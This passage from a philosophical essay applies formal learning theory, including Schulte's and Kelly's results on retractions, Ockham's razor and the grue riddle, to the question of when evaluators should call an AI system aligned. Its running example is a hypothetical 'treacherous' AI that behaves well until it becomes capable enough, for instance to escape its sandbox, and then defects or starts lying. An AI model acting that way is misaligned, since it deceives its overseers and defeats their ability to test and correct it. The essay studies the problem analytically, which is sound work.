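Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's approach needed help from independent norms of rational belief, perhaps Bayesian ones. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, proposed still judging methods only by how well they serve an inquirer's aims, but considering aims besides convergence. Schulte credits Kelly with this suggestion in *From Learning Theory to Particle Physics*. Someone who wants the truth presumably also wants to find it soon and without repeatedly changing her mind.

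### Speed

The *convergence time* of a method on a stream is the first stage from which it always gives the true hypothesis. If there is no such stage, the convergence time is infinite.

Speed by itself is a trivial aim, because a tester who announces T(5) at the start and never reconsiders has the best possible convergence time if T(5) is true, and an infinite one otherwise. Schulte therefore asks which *reliable* methods are fast. None is fastest on every stream, since for any hypothesis there is a reliable method that begins by guessing it. But some reliable methods are needlessly slow. One method *dominates* another in convergence time if it is at least as fast on every stream and faster on at least one. A reliable method is *data-minimal* if no other reliable method dominates it.

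Schulte's Theorem 8 shows that a reliable method is data-minimal if and only if, on every possible record, it gives a conjecture that it would keep forever on some possible continuation of that record. Schulte calls this taking the conjecture seriously. A method fails this condition if it ever gives a question mark, which isn't one of the hypotheses, or a conjecture that it will drop whatever happens next.

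To see why a data-minimal method must pass, suppose that a reliable method fails the test on some record. Because it is reliable, it will give a conjecture on some longer record that it would keep on at least one stream. Let H be its conjecture on the shortest such record. One observation earlier, the method was not yet giving an answer that it would keep on any stream. If we change the method to give H at that point, the new version settles on H one stage sooner on at least one stream. It is no slower on any other, because the original had not settled at that point on any stream. The original is therefore not data-minimal.

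Suppose a laboratory suspends judgement through ten good stages and says "aligned" after the eleventh. If it said "aligned" after the tenth instead, it would settle on the right answer one stage sooner on the aligned stream and no later on any other.

For the other direction, suppose that a reliable method always takes its conjectures seriously, and that a rival is faster on some stream. At some stage of that stream, the rival has settled on the truth while the first method still gives a different hypothesis, H′. The first method would keep H′ from that stage on in some other stream that begins with the same record, and H′ must be true there because the method is reliable. At that stage of the other stream, the first method has already settled on the truth and the rival is still wrong. The rival is therefore slower there, so it does not dominate.

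The theorem rules out waiting, but it allows testers to keep predicting defection. The laboratory that predicts a defection at the next stage a thousand times, and then says "aligned", is data-minimal, because each prediction would be its final answer if the defection came when predicted. Requiring speed therefore meets only half of Salmon's objection, since testers must give an answer on every record but may still answer that emeralds are grue.

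### Retractions

Schulte's second additional aim is to retract as few conjectures as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the preference for stable beliefs back to Plato. Schulte cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who pointed out that changing theories requires a scientific community to retrain and get new equipment. A developer who withdraws a verdict of "aligned" may likewise have to withdraw products and abandon plans that relied on it.

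Dominance worked as a standard for speed, but it does not work for retractions, because in the capability-stage model every reliable method is dominated by another reliable method. Suppose a laboratory suspends judgement at first, says "aligned" after k good stages, and then follows the natural rule. It would do better to wait one more stage, which avoids a retraction if the system defects at stage k+1 and otherwise leaves the number of retractions unchanged. The same argument then favours waiting yet another stage, but a laboratory that always waited longer would never say "aligned", and so would not be reliable.

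Schulte illustrates the trap with a question about AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that some computer program matches human intelligence. Suppose that researchers who believe this build one program after another, without success. If they want to be sure of reaching the truth, they must be prepared to give up at some point. Yet whenever they are about to give up, trying one more program first looks better, because it would spare them a retraction if it succeeded and wouldn't add one if it failed. Researchers who always reason this way will never conclude that machine intelligence is impossible, even if it is.

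In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte proves that a reliable method undominated in retractions exists if and only if the evidence is certain to settle the question eventually. Every reliable method is therefore dominated in retractions on any question that requires induction, since the evidence may never settle it.

Schulte therefore turns to the *minimax* criterion, which compares methods by their worst case, the largest number of retractions a method makes on any possible stream. A reliable method *minimaxes retractions* if no other reliable method has a smaller maximum. Without the restriction to reliable methods, an inquirer who never goes beyond the evidence would do best, because they never retract anything. In the basic model, the smallest possible maximum for a reliable method is one, which the natural rule achieves.

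People often complain that minimax reasoning is too timid, since it is sometimes worth risking a bad outcome for the chance of a very good one. Schulte replies that a method can have the best worst case and also be data-minimal. Any conjecture such a method makes might be its last, so it can still be right immediately despite the limit on retractions.

### Three rules compared

A "threshold-5 rule" shows how the two criteria work together. It gives T(5) as long as the record is consistent with T(5), and otherwise gives the same answer as the natural rule. The table compares it with the natural rule and the cautious rule on four streams.

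| True hypothesis | Natural rule | Cautious rule | Threshold-5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (aligned) | "aligned" throughout; settles at stage 1; no retractions | question mark throughout; never settles; no retractions | T(5) for four stages, then "aligned"; settles at stage 5; one retraction |
| T(3) | "aligned" for two stages, then T(3); settles at stage 3; one retraction | question mark for two stages, then T(3); settles at stage 3; no retractions | T(5) for two stages, then T(3); settles at stage 3; one retraction |
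| T(5) | "aligned" for four stages, then T(5); settles at stage 5; one retraction | question mark for four stages, then T(5); settles at stage 5; no retractions | T(5) throughout; settles at stage 1; no retractions |
| T(8) | "aligned" for seven stages, then T(8); settles at stage 8; one retraction | question mark for seven stages, then T(8); settles at stage 8; no retractions | T(5) for four stages, "aligned" for three, then T(8); settles at stage 8; two retractions |

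The cautious rule has the fewest retractions in every row, but it is not reliable. The natural rule also dominates it in convergence time, because it converges faster on the aligned stream and equally fast on all the others.

The threshold-5 rule is a more serious competitor. It is reliable, and it passes the test of Theorem 8, since it would keep T(5) if the defection came at stage 5. It beats the natural rule on both speed and retractions if T(5) is true, but loses on both if the system is aligned. Neither rule dominates the other, and someone confident of a turn at stage 5 would have no reason to switch. The natural rule does better in the last row because a tester who has guessed a threshold and seen it pass must eventually say "aligned" or be unreliable, and a later defection can then force a second retraction. No stream makes the natural rule retract twice in this way.

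### Why only the natural rule passes

Schulte's Proposition 11, which he proved with Kelly, extends the comparison to all possible rules. In the riddle with infinitely many critical times, the natural projection rule is the only reliable and data-minimal rule that minimises the maximum number of retractions.

The natural rule meets all the conditions. It is reliable, it retracts at most once, which is the lowest possible maximum, and it is data-minimal by Theorem 8. It keeps "aligned" for ever on the aligned stream, and once it has given T(c) after a defection at stage c, it never changes again.

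To show that no other rule meets these requirements, let M be any rule that does. The proof derives what M must output on every possible record.

1. Because M is reliable, it must say "aligned" after some number of good stages. Let m be the smallest such number.
2. Suppose m is greater than 1. After the first good stage, M does not say "aligned", and because it is data-minimal, it cannot give a question mark. It must therefore give some T(c). By stage m it has dropped T(c), which is one retraction.
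3. Now let the system defect at stage m+1. The record proves T(m+1), so M must drop "aligned", which is a second retraction. But the natural rule never makes more than one, so M does not minimax retractions. This contradicts what we assumed about M, so m must be 1, and M says "aligned" after the first good stage.
4. By Theorem 8, M would keep this conjecture for ever on some possible stream. Since M is reliable, "aligned" must be true on that stream, and the only such stream is the one on which every stage is good. M therefore says "aligned" for as long as the stages are good.
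5. If the first defection comes at stage c, T(c) is the only hypothesis left. A data-minimal rule must adopt it immediately.

M thus gives the same answer as the natural rule on every record, which proves the proposition.

The proof uses only facts about which records are consistent with which hypotheses. It does not assume that alignment is more probable than treachery, or that nature is uniform. Kelly explains the result by the simplicity of the natural conjecture, but the proof does not need the idea of simplicity either.

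The result depends on counting all retractions equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Konstantin Genin and Kelly distinguish retractions that replace a falsehood with the truth from "regressive" ones, which replace the truth with a falsehood. Only regressive retractions look like failures, and the threshold-5 rule never makes one. On the stream for T(8), it moves from one false hypothesis, T(5), to another, "aligned", and then to the truth. If testers counted only regressive retractions, Salmon's objection would regain some force, because many grue-like rules would do as well as the natural one.

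However, testers may care less about when a system will defect than about whether it will. Suppose the threshold-5 rule has to answer only this yes-or-no question, and T(8) is true. It correctly predicts defection for four stages, wrongly answers "aligned" for the next three, and returns to its first answer after the defection. Giving up the correct answer was a regressive retraction. The natural rule answers "aligned" until the defection and "it defects" afterwards, so its only retraction replaces a false answer with a true one. The natural rule therefore does better on the yes-or-no question, even under the stricter way of counting. Schulte also proves a counterpart of Proposition 11 for a question with the same structure, whether there exists a particle that experiments have not yet detected.

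### What the result asks of an AI evaluator

Applied to AI, Proposition 11 implies that an evaluator should say "aligned" after the first good stage and keep saying so until the system defects. This advice sounds reckless, so it matters which of the aims leads to which part of it.

The limit on retractions lets the evaluator wait before saying "aligned". If she cared only about reliability and retractions, she could suspend judgement for ten stages or ten thousand, as long as she would eventually say "aligned" if the good stages continued. On a clean record she may say "no opinion yet" or "aligned", but she may not predict a defection at a particular later stage. Once she has said "aligned", she must keep that verdict while the record stays clean. If she wavered, she would use up her one retraction, and reliability would require her to return to "aligned" if the good stages continued. A later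 defection would then force a second retraction.

Only the demand for speed requires the verdict "aligned" at once, and that speed benefits the evaluator only if the system is aligned. Suppose a second rule suspends judgement through ten good stages and then follows the natural rule. If the system is aligned, the natural rule settles ten stages sooner. If the system is treacherous with any threshold c, both rules settle at stage c, so an early verdict of "aligned" never helps the evaluator discover treachery sooner.

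Convergence time also does not reflect the false verdicts a method gives before it settles. On the stream for T(8), the natural rule gives the false verdict "aligned" seven times. The rule that waits ten stages settles at the same stage but gives no false verdicts. An evaluator who would rather give no verdict than a false one therefore has a reason to wait that data-minimality does not capture.

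Schulte found that the aim of avoiding error could not guide inquiry by itself. If a question requires real induction, no reliable method has an upper limit on how many false conjectures it may make. In the AI case, suppose that a method would settle on "aligned" after k stages if every stage were good. It would then give a hundred false verdicts on a system with threshold k+100, and more on a system with a higher threshold. Waiting longer moves the errors to higher thresholds but doesn't limit their number. Schulte says that an inquirer whose aims conflict has to balance them subjectively. In the basic model, speed conflicts with avoiding error but not with keeping retractions few.

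The theory does not determine how long to wait. That depends on how much harm a false "aligned" would do compared with a late one, and the number of stages before convergence does not measure either harm. A developer could also adopt "aligned" only as a working assumption and still decline to release the system.

### Would a grue-speaker reach a different verdict?

Goodman's puzzle raises a further worry about Proposition 11. The natural rule looks natural to people who speak of green and blue. If a speaker of the grue-bleen language could use the same proof to show that all emeralds are grue, the proof would reflect only a choice of words.

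Suppose the critical time in her definitions is 5. If every emerald is green, she will record "grue" four times and "bleen" from then on. If every emerald is grue(5), she will record "grue" every time. So she will report no change in the second case, though an English speaker would say that the colour changes at time 5.

Someone who speaks in terms of grue and bleen can still count retractions. Suppose she begins with "all emeralds are grue" and has to give this up because the fifth emerald is bleen. If bleen emeralds keep appearing, then to be reliable she must at some point conjecture that all later ones will be bleen too. The eighth emerald may then turn out to be grue (blue, in English), and she must retract again. If she had begun with "grue before time 5 and bleen from then on", she would have needed at most one retraction. That conjecture is her translation of "all emeralds are green",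 and Schulte confirms that the theory recommends it to her.

The two speakers agree because the proof depends only on entailment, and a correct translation preserves entailment. In either language, a finite record can entail "all emeralds are grue(5)" but not "all emeralds are green". Salmon had to require that inductive rules not depend on language, whereas in Schulte's approach this independence follows from his definition of success.

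The point has some force for AI, because treachery can be described without mentioning any change. Bostrom's treacherous AI does whatever best serves its own goals at every stage, so its behaviour is constant when described in terms of those goals. This might be a reason to think treachery more probable than it first appears. But the new description doesn't change which observations the hypothesis predicts, so the same records contradict it, and each rule may still need the same number of retractions.

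The set of possibilities that the inquirer admits breaks the symmetry between green and grue. In the basic model, at every stage some possible stream departs from the all-green stream, but none departs from the grue(5) stream after stage 5. The philosopher David Chart found another set of hypotheses for which the same criteria select grue. In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepted Chart's construction as correct and replied that an inquirer can use his own theory to choose among the hypotheses she takes seriously, but not to decide which ones to take seriously.

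## How does Kelly connect Ockham's razor with fewer retractions?

Proposition 11 selects the natural projection rule without any reference to simplicity. Yet most people would cite simplicity as their reason for preferring "all emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are grue". Ockham's razor, named after the fourteenth-century theologian William of Ockham, is the maxim that one should prefer the simpler theory, other things being equal. Kelly argues that inquirers who prefer simpler theories risk fewer retractions on the way to the truth, not that such theories are more likely to be true. He defines simplicity so that it reflects how many retractions a question can force on an inquirer.

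### Why a fixed preference cannot indicate the truth

*Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly 2005) begins with an objection to the razor. An instrument can indicate something only if its reading changes when that thing changes. Just as a broken thermometer gives the same reading in any weather, Ockham's razor selects the simple theory however complex the truth is. The natural rule's verdict of "aligned" has the same defect. After ten good stages, the rule gives that verdict whether the system is aligned or has a threshold of 11 or 500.

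Kelly rejects the usual defences of Ockham's razor. Some philosophers argue that simple theories are easier to test and explain more. But a complex truth would lack these virtues, and wanting the truth to have them is no reason to think it does. Bayesians can give simple theories a higher prior probability (their probability before the evidence comes in), but this assumes the preference it was supposed to justify.

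Kelly thinks that even an apparently fair prior favours the simple theory from the start. Suppose a simple theory and a complex one each get a probability of one half, and the complex theory could be true in ten different ways, each with a probability of one twentieth. If the evidence fits only the simple theory and one of those ten ways, the simple theory ends up ten times as probable as the complex one. But it was already ten times as probable as that one way before the evidence came in, so the evidence did not create the advantage.

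The razor eventually leads to the truth, but that does not justify it either, because Salmon's unwanted rules also lead there eventually. Kelly compares this defence to saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

Kelly (2007) explains the connection in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* by describing a driver who is lost in a small town and asks a resident for directions. The resident sends every stranger to the same highway ramp, without knowing where any of them lives. The advice is good even for someone who lives in the opposite direction, because a driver who ignores it ends up on mountain tracks, turns round and passes the resident again before taking the highway. In the same way, an inquirer who follows the razor takes "the straightest possible path to the truth", which may still have many turns but avoids an unnecessary one at the start.

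### Empirical effects and the extra retraction

Kelly applies this idea to science through *empirical effects*. An effect that exists may take arbitrarily long to appear, but one that doesn't exist never will. Suppose a physicist measures a quantity ever more precisely, and the true law is a straight line with a very slight tilt. At first the measurements all fit a flat line. Eventually they become precise enough to rule that out, and the physicist has detected an effect. A slight curve in the line would be a further effect, which might take much longer to appear.

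Kelly's easiest example is a machine that emits finitely many particles at irregular intervals, and an inquirer has to work out how many. Following the razor means not counting particles that have not yet appeared. Suppose that two have appeared, that an inquirer who is tired of retracting jumps ahead to "three", and that an adversary, whom Kelly calls nature, controls the machine. The adversary can now stop emitting particles. If no more ever come, the answer is two, so a reliable inquirer must eventually go back to "two". The adversary can then release the third particle, and the inquirer has to return to "three".

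This inquirer has made two retractions since first saying "three". Someone who stayed with "two" until the third particle appeared would have made one. The adversary can force one more retraction from each of them for every later particle, so the impatient inquirer's total stays one higher. An immediate third particle would have spared her a retraction, but Kelly's argument concerns the worst case.

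The question "aligned or not?" has the same structure, and the only possible effect is the first defection. If a reliable evaluator says "treacherous" before any defection has been seen, the adversary can force two retractions. An evaluator who follows the natural rule of saying "aligned" until a defection appears retracts at most once.

### An efficiency theorem

Kelly's theorem of 2007 covers every problem in which the inquirer has to identify a finite set of effects. The *complexity* of a stream, given a record, is the number of effects in the stream that have not yet appeared in the record. A method satisfies Ockham's razor if it always either names exactly the effects seen so far or suspends judgement. A method is *stalwart* if, once it has named exactly the effects seen so far, it keeps that answer until a new effect appears.

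The theorem counts three kinds of loss: the number of false answers a method gives, the number of retractions it makes, and the stages at which it makes them. A later retraction is worse than an earlier one because the inquirer has held the retracted opinion for longer and may have built more on it. Kelly counts one method as better than another only if it does at least as well on all three and better on at least one, so he does not weigh the losses against one another.

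Since there may be any number of effects, no reliable method has an upper limit on its retractions over all streams. Computer scientists have a similar problem, because most programs take longer on longer inputs, so they compare worst cases among inputs of the same length. Kelly likewise compares methods among streams of the same complexity, meaning those with the same number of effects still to come.

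A reliable method is *efficient* on a record if, at every level of complexity, its worst case is at least as good as that of any reliable method that gave the same answers up to that point. It is *strongly beaten* if one of those methods has a better worst case at every level that is still possible. According to Kelly's Theorem 1, the following statements about a reliable method are equivalent from any record onwards:

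1. It satisfies Ockham's razor and is stalwart.
2. It is efficient.
3. It is never strongly beaten.

Every reliable method that departs from the razor, or drops the simplest answer without cause, is therefore strongly beaten at some point.

The proof generalises the particle story. If n effects are still to come, a stalwart method that satisfies the razor retracts at most once for each of them. The adversary can make any other reliable method retract n times too, by waiting after each effect until the method gives the simplest answer. A method that has guessed at an unseen effect must first return to the simplest answer, which adds one more retraction.

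The table compares the natural rule for the question "aligned or not?" with a reliable method that outputs "treacherous" on a clean record. It includes only losses from that record onwards.

| Method | Worst case if no defection ever comes | Worst case if a defection comes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rule | no false answers, no retractions | no limit on false answers, one retraction |
| "Treacherous" on a clean record | at least one false answer and one retraction | no limit on false answers, at least two retractions |

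Only when the system is aligned do the two methods differ in how many false answers they can give. If it isn't aligned, a late enough defection can make any reliable method give any number of false answers. The last column therefore gives an evaluator who cares mainly about false verdicts of "aligned" no reason to prefer the natural rule.

In *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend the result to problems where background knowledge rules out some sets of effects. They assume that each theory corresponds to exactly one set of effects and that there are no "short skeptical paths". A skeptical path is a series of growing sets of effects, each making a different theory true, along which an adversary could lead an inquirer from theory to theory. A path is short if it does not fit into any longer path, although longer ones exist elsewhere. Short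 paths can matter when several theories are equally simple, because an inquirer who guesses one of them may then avoid the extra retraction at some levels of complexity. The question "aligned or not?" meets both conditions, since its only path of more than one step leads from no defection to a defection.

The timing of retractions matters for an evaluator who has already violated Ockham's razor. Suppose she has said "treacherous" through ten stages of good behaviour. Returning to "aligned" is itself a retraction, so counting retractions alone gives her no reason to switch now rather than later. But if she is reliable, the adversary can force her to make that retraction anyway, and it is better to make it early. Kelly's argument therefore supports returning to the razor, however long someone has ignored it.

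### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on comparing worst cases. Kelly points out that the razor has no general advantage in the *expected* number of retractions (the average weighted by probability). In an example with the same structure as "aligned or not?", he compares the razor with a rule that predicts an effect until stage i, then switches to predicting none if no effect has appeared. Let a be the probability that no effect ever comes, b the probability that one comes by stage i, and c the probability that one comes later. The razor retracts once whenever an effect comes, so its expected number of retractions is b + c. The other rule retracts once if no effect ever comes and twice if one comes after stage i, so its expected number is a + 2c.

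Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is aligned, a 60% chance that it will defect within ten stages, and a 10% chance that it will defect later. The natural rule then has 0.7 expected retractions. A rule that outputs "treacherous" for ten stages and then switches to "aligned" if the system has not defected has 0.5. Kelly shows that the razor does better than every rival of this kind only if the simple answer has a prior probability of at least one half. The theorem therefore gives no reason to start with "aligned" if the evaluator thinks treachery is more likely than not and wants to minimise expected retractions.

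The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who discloses that Kelly is a friend, writes in the online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016) that he knows of almost no defence of the razor besides Kelly's that avoids begging the question, changing the subject or making massive assumptions about the world. He finds some of the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, but expects this to be fixable. The alignment example supports his reservation, because the natural rule loses its advantage when rules are judged by averages instead of worst cases.

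Other researchers have taken up Kelly's standard as an alternative to Bayesian updating. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) describes agents who differ in their "switching tolerance", the number of times they are willing to change their minds about a proposition. In the basic model, a reliable evaluator can say "aligned" on a clean record if, and only if, they will tolerate at least one change of mind.

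### Can an inquirer do better by tossing a coin?

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson proved that random methods cannot do better than Ockham's razor. The question arises because Kelly's argument involves an adversary, and choosing at random can protect against one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who knows your fixed choice can always beat it, so the best protection is to choose at random.

They count a random method's losses both by its expected number of retractions and by its *retractions in chance*, which add up every drop in the probability that the method gives a particular answer. If the probability that an evaluator says "aligned" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that counts as 0.3 of a retraction. By either measure, methods that satisfy the razor and are stalwart remain efficient, even against random competitors.

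Randomness does not help, because the adversary does not need to predict the coin tosses. If no more effects appear, a reliable random method must become almost certain to give the true answer. The adversary waits until the method is almost certain to give the simplest answer and then reveals the next effect, which forces almost a full retraction. An evaluator that tosses a coin at each stage to choose between "aligned" and "no opinion" does worse than one that settles on either, because it will sometimes withdraw "aligned" when the evidence has not changed.

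### Simplicity ranks

Kelly's theorem fits the question "aligned or not?" directly, but the question about thresholds is different. An effect can appear arbitrarily late, whereas a defection at stage 4 either appears at stage 4 or never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measure of simplicity that works for any list of hypotheses:

1. Give rank 0 to every hypothesis that some finite record would prove, and remove these hypotheses from the list.
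2. Give rank 1 to every remaining hypothesis that some finite record would prove if the removed ones were impossible, and remove these too.
3. Continue with rank 2, rank 3 and so on, until no more hypotheses can be removed.

A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. Kelly instead gives the simplest stream complexity 0 and more complex streams higher numbers. One passage of the encyclopedia also reverses the ranks.

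In the basic model, every threshold hypothesis is verifiable and so has rank 0. A is not verifiable, but once the threshold hypotheses are removed, it is the only hypothesis left and any clean record entails it. A therefore has rank 1, and the procedure ends with an empty list.

The highest rank is the lowest limit on retractions that a reliable method can guarantee. No method can guarantee fewer, because an adversary can force at least n retractions if some hypothesis has rank n. By definition, no record can prove that hypothesis against the hypotheses of rank n−1 and above. The adversary can therefore present evidence for it until the method adopts it, then switch to another hypothesis of rank at least n−1, and repeat. In the basic model the highest rank is 1, which matches the single retraction that the natural rule may need.

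The encyclopedia also states an Ockham theorem based on these ranks. A method minimises its retractions if and only if it adopts only the uniquely simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and changes its mind only when new evidence contradicts the hypothesis that was simplest until then. On a clean record, A outranks every remaining threshold, so an evaluator who limits her retractions must not name a threshold.

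### Avoiding moves from truth to falsehood

Kelly's later work with Genin starts from the weaker aim of avoiding regressive retractions, which are changes from a true conjecture to a false one. This aim has a long history in the theory of knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, true opinions have little value as long as the person holding them could easily lose them. Some modern philosophers hold that a true belief is knowledge only if no further truth would lead the believer to abandon it.

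A reliable inquirer who abandons the truth in a regressive retraction must eventually return to it, so she goes in a circle. In *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, Genin and Kelly define a *cycle* as a series of conjectures in which each contradicts the one before and the last entails the first. They prove that a reliable method without cycles must satisfy a version of Ockham's razor that requires every conjecture to be refutable given the evidence so far.

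This requirement has very different consequences for two questions about the same AI. If the question is "aligned or not?", an evaluator must not answer "treacherous" while the AI's record is clean. That answer is not refutable, because if the system were aligned, no later record would contradict it. To correct the answer, she would have to switch to "aligned" without a refutation, and a defection could then make her switch back to "treacherous".

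If the question is "aligned, or treacherous at which threshold?", she may predict T(2), then T(3), and so on up to T(100), before she says "aligned". Each prediction is refuted by a good result at the stage it names. If she keeps each prediction until then, she never returns to an earlier one. But if she predicted T(5) and switched to "aligned" after stage 3, a defection at stage 5 would send her back to T(5), completing a cycle. Genin and Kelly prove more generally that a reliable method whose conjectures always fit the evidence avoids cycles exactly when it never adopts a contrary conjecture before the evidence has refuted the current one.

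In *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, Kelly and Genin also allow an inquirer to conjecture that one of several answers is true. An evaluator who has seen four good stages may then say "the threshold is between 5 and 10", which six more good stages would refute. She may not say "the system will defect at some stage", although this is a weaker and safer claim. An evaluator who aims to avoid cycles may therefore warn of defection only if she gives a deadline. A warning without a deadline may still be true and reasonable, and someone who thinks a later defection is possible can also express that by suspending judgement, which is always permitted.

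The two questions show that this notion of simplicity differs from rank. For Genin and Kelly, one hypothesis is simpler than another if its truth would make the other false but would never lead to the other's refutation. By this definition, A is simpler than "treacherous at some threshold". But A is not simpler than T(5), even though A has the higher rank, because stage 5 would refute T(5) if A were true.

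Real test results are often rates, such as three defections in ten thousand trials. Kelly and Genin have a statistical form of the razor for these, which requires that the chance of giving an answer more complex than the truth never exceed a chosen limit, α. They prove that any method must obey this razor to avoid cycles in chance of size α. For an evaluator testing whether the defection rate is above zero, the razor limits the chance of wrongly accusing an aligned system. She might prefer to limit the chance of clearing a treacherous one. But no fixed number of trials can do that for every possible defection rate without a high risk of false alarms, because a rate close enough to zero will nearly always produce the same results as zero.

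### Simplicity is not shortness

Many people in machine learning think of simplicity as brevity. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best theory gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, usually measured in computer code. Kelly objects that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. One language might use a single digit for a function that adds one and a million digits for a very complicated function, while another might do the reverse.

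Defenders reply that a program in one language can run in another with a translator added, so the program lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. Kelly answers that the translator can be arbitrarily long, so for any two theories someone could design a language that reverses which one counts as simpler. The ranking also depends on how the data are coded. A run of green emeralds gives a row of identical digits if the instrument records green and blue, but a run of grue emeralds does so if it records grue and bleen.

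Simplicity ranks, like Proposition 11, do not change under such translations. A simpler theory can also take longer to state. In particle physics, a theory's rank is the number of independent conservation laws it contains, so a theory with a longer list of laws can be simpler. Each additional law forbids more reactions, which gives experiments more ways to refute the theory.

Neither measure shows which goals training tends to produce. A has rank 1 because of the list of hypotheses and the observations they predict. It would have the same rank whether the developers trained the system to be honest or to deceive them, so its rank is not evidence of what the training did.

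Brevity might have more to do with training. Kelly complains that the conventions of computer code have no bearing on particles or galaxies, but a neural network is itself a way of encoding functions, and training may well reach some functions more easily than others in that encoding. But that would not mean that training favours alignment. "Behaves well until stage c and then defects" is a longer phrase than "behaves well", but the phrases describe behaviour, not what the network has stored. A network with one crude goal, and enough skill to work out that good behaviour serves that goal for now, might need less storage than one that had learned everything people value. Only research on training can determine which kind of network it tends to produce.

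### Does efficiency justify confidence?

An evaluator about to test stage 11 wants to know what will happen there. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, argues that Kelly's theorems don't help with such predictions. In his example, accepted aerodynamics has a grue-like rival, which predicts that aircraft that engineers judge safe will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Both theories fit all the evidence so far. Kelly holds that Ockham's razor is the main basis for choosing between such theories. But if the case for the razor is only that it avoids a possible extra retraction, it gives tomorrow's passengers no reason to expect a safe flight. Fitzpatrick adapts this point from Salmon, who objected that Popper's philosophy of science left no reason to rely on well-tested theories in practice.

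One reply Fitzpatrick considers is that Kelly might say an efficient inquirer can also be a Bayesian, whose degrees of belief measure confidence and converge to the truth with few reversals. Fitzpatrick answers that the justification for these degrees of belief would still concern the long run, not the accuracy of the next prediction.

The better reply is that nobody has solved the problem of induction in a way that would justify confidence in predictions, so inquirers should accept the guarantee they can have. Fitzpatrick concedes that no fully adequate theory of inductive support exists, but he still thinks an account of science that leaves out this confidence has not justified the way science works.

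Kelly's theorem can survive this objection if confidence comes from somewhere else. Fitzpatrick mentions the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that background knowledge often justifies the inferences we credit to simplicity. This seems right for aircraft, since engineers understand what keeps a wing up and know of nothing that would change it tomorrow. Evaluators of AI know much less about what produces a system's good behaviour, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky have given specific reasons why that behaviour might change as the system becomes more capable. The objection is therefore more serious for AI than in Fitzpatrick's aircraft example.

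Statistical learning theory aims to keep the expected error of predictions low, so it might seem able to fill the gap. Steel (2009), in *Testability and Ockham's Razor*, found that it agrees exactly with formal learning theory on a class of problems that includes Goodman's riddle. Steel calls these problems "strongly VC ordered", after the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a set of hypotheses is the largest number of cases for which the set can fit every possible combination of outcomes. The set that contains only the aligned hypothesis, A, has dimension 0, because A cannot fit a defection at any stage. The set of all threshold hypotheses has dimension 1, because for any one stage after the first, some threshold predicts a good result and another predicts a defection, but no threshold predicts a defection at one stage and a good result at a later one. By this measure,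 A is more testable than the set of thresholds, and statistical learning theory, like formal learning theory, prefers A while it fits the data.

The standard guarantees of statistical learning theory, however, apply to new cases drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. A weak AI and a strong one may be different sources, like Yudkowsky's two barrels. A sample from the first ten stages, however large, contains no case on which A and T(11) differ.

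## Does the verdict change with the kinds of treachery considered?

By Proposition 11, the recommended verdict on a clean record is "aligned" if the system might start to defect at any stage and would then never stop. An evaluator might instead think that defection could start only at certain stages, or that a system might defect for a while and then behave well again. Schulte applied the same criteria (reliability, speed and few retractions) to several such variants of Goodman's riddle, and the resulting recommendation is not always the same.

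### One known threshold

Suppose an evaluator knows that a system will either defect from stage 6 on or never defect, perhaps because stage 6 is when it could first escape its sandbox. Then only A and T(6) are possible. Schulte calls the version with emeralds the one-shot riddle. It is the simplest problem of its kind, because if only one stream were possible, the inquirer would know the answer before observing anything.

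The evaluator can suspend judgement for five stages and base her verdict on the sixth. She will never give a false verdict or retract one, but she will settle only at stage 6, even if the system is aligned. The natural rule settles at stage 1 if the system is aligned and at stage 6 if it is treacherous, so it is faster, but it risks one retraction. Schulte finds waiting attractive if the critical time is tomorrow or a week away, but thinks twenty years may be too long.

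Wanting a fast answer is not a reason to choose "aligned", though. An evaluator who predicts T(6) from the start settles at stage 1 if the system is treacherous and at stage 6 if it is aligned, also with at most one retraction. Both hypotheses imply good behaviour for the first five stages, and the behaviour at stage 6 shows which is true.

Arvan's example is a model that starts lying on a fixed date. For an evaluator who considers only that function and the truthful one, this is a one-shot riddle, because the evaluator can wait for the date. Waiting is harder when the stages are levels of capability, because an evaluator reaches stage 6 only if someone builds a stage-6 system and runs it, whereas a gemmologist only has to let time pass to reach the critical time.

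### A highest possible threshold

Now suppose that the threshold could be any stage up to a known maximum, m. The evaluator can again learn the answer without retracting, by waiting until stage m. But a data-minimal rule has to conjecture immediately, and that conjecture may turn out false. Speed therefore conflicts with avoiding retractions, and the recommendation depends on which matters more to the evaluator.

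If she prioritises avoiding retractions, she waits. If she prioritises speed, she can still choose a data-minimal rule with the fewest retractions in the worst case. Schulte's Proposition 12 shows that exactly two reliable, data-minimal rules never need more than one retraction. One is the natural rule, and the other predicts T(m), a defection at the last possible threshold, until the record contradicts it.

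The table traces both rules for m = 3, along with a third rule that predicts T(2) first and otherwise follows the natural rule. The table omits T(1) because a defection at stage 1 proves T(1), and all three rules then give the same answer.

| True hypothesis | Natural rule | T(3)-first rule | T(2)-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "aligned" throughout; settles at stage 1; no retractions | T(3) for two stages, then "aligned"; settles at stage 3; one retraction | T(2) for one stage, then "aligned"; settles at stage 2; one retraction |
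| T(2) | "aligned" for one stage, then T(2); settles at stage 2; one retraction | T(3) for one stage, then T(2); settles at stage 2; one retraction | T(2) throughout; settles at stage 1; no retractions |
| T(3) | "aligned" for two stages, then T(3); settles at stage 3; one retraction | T(3) throughout; settles at stage 1; no retractions | T(2), then "aligned", then T(3); settles at stage 3; two retractions |

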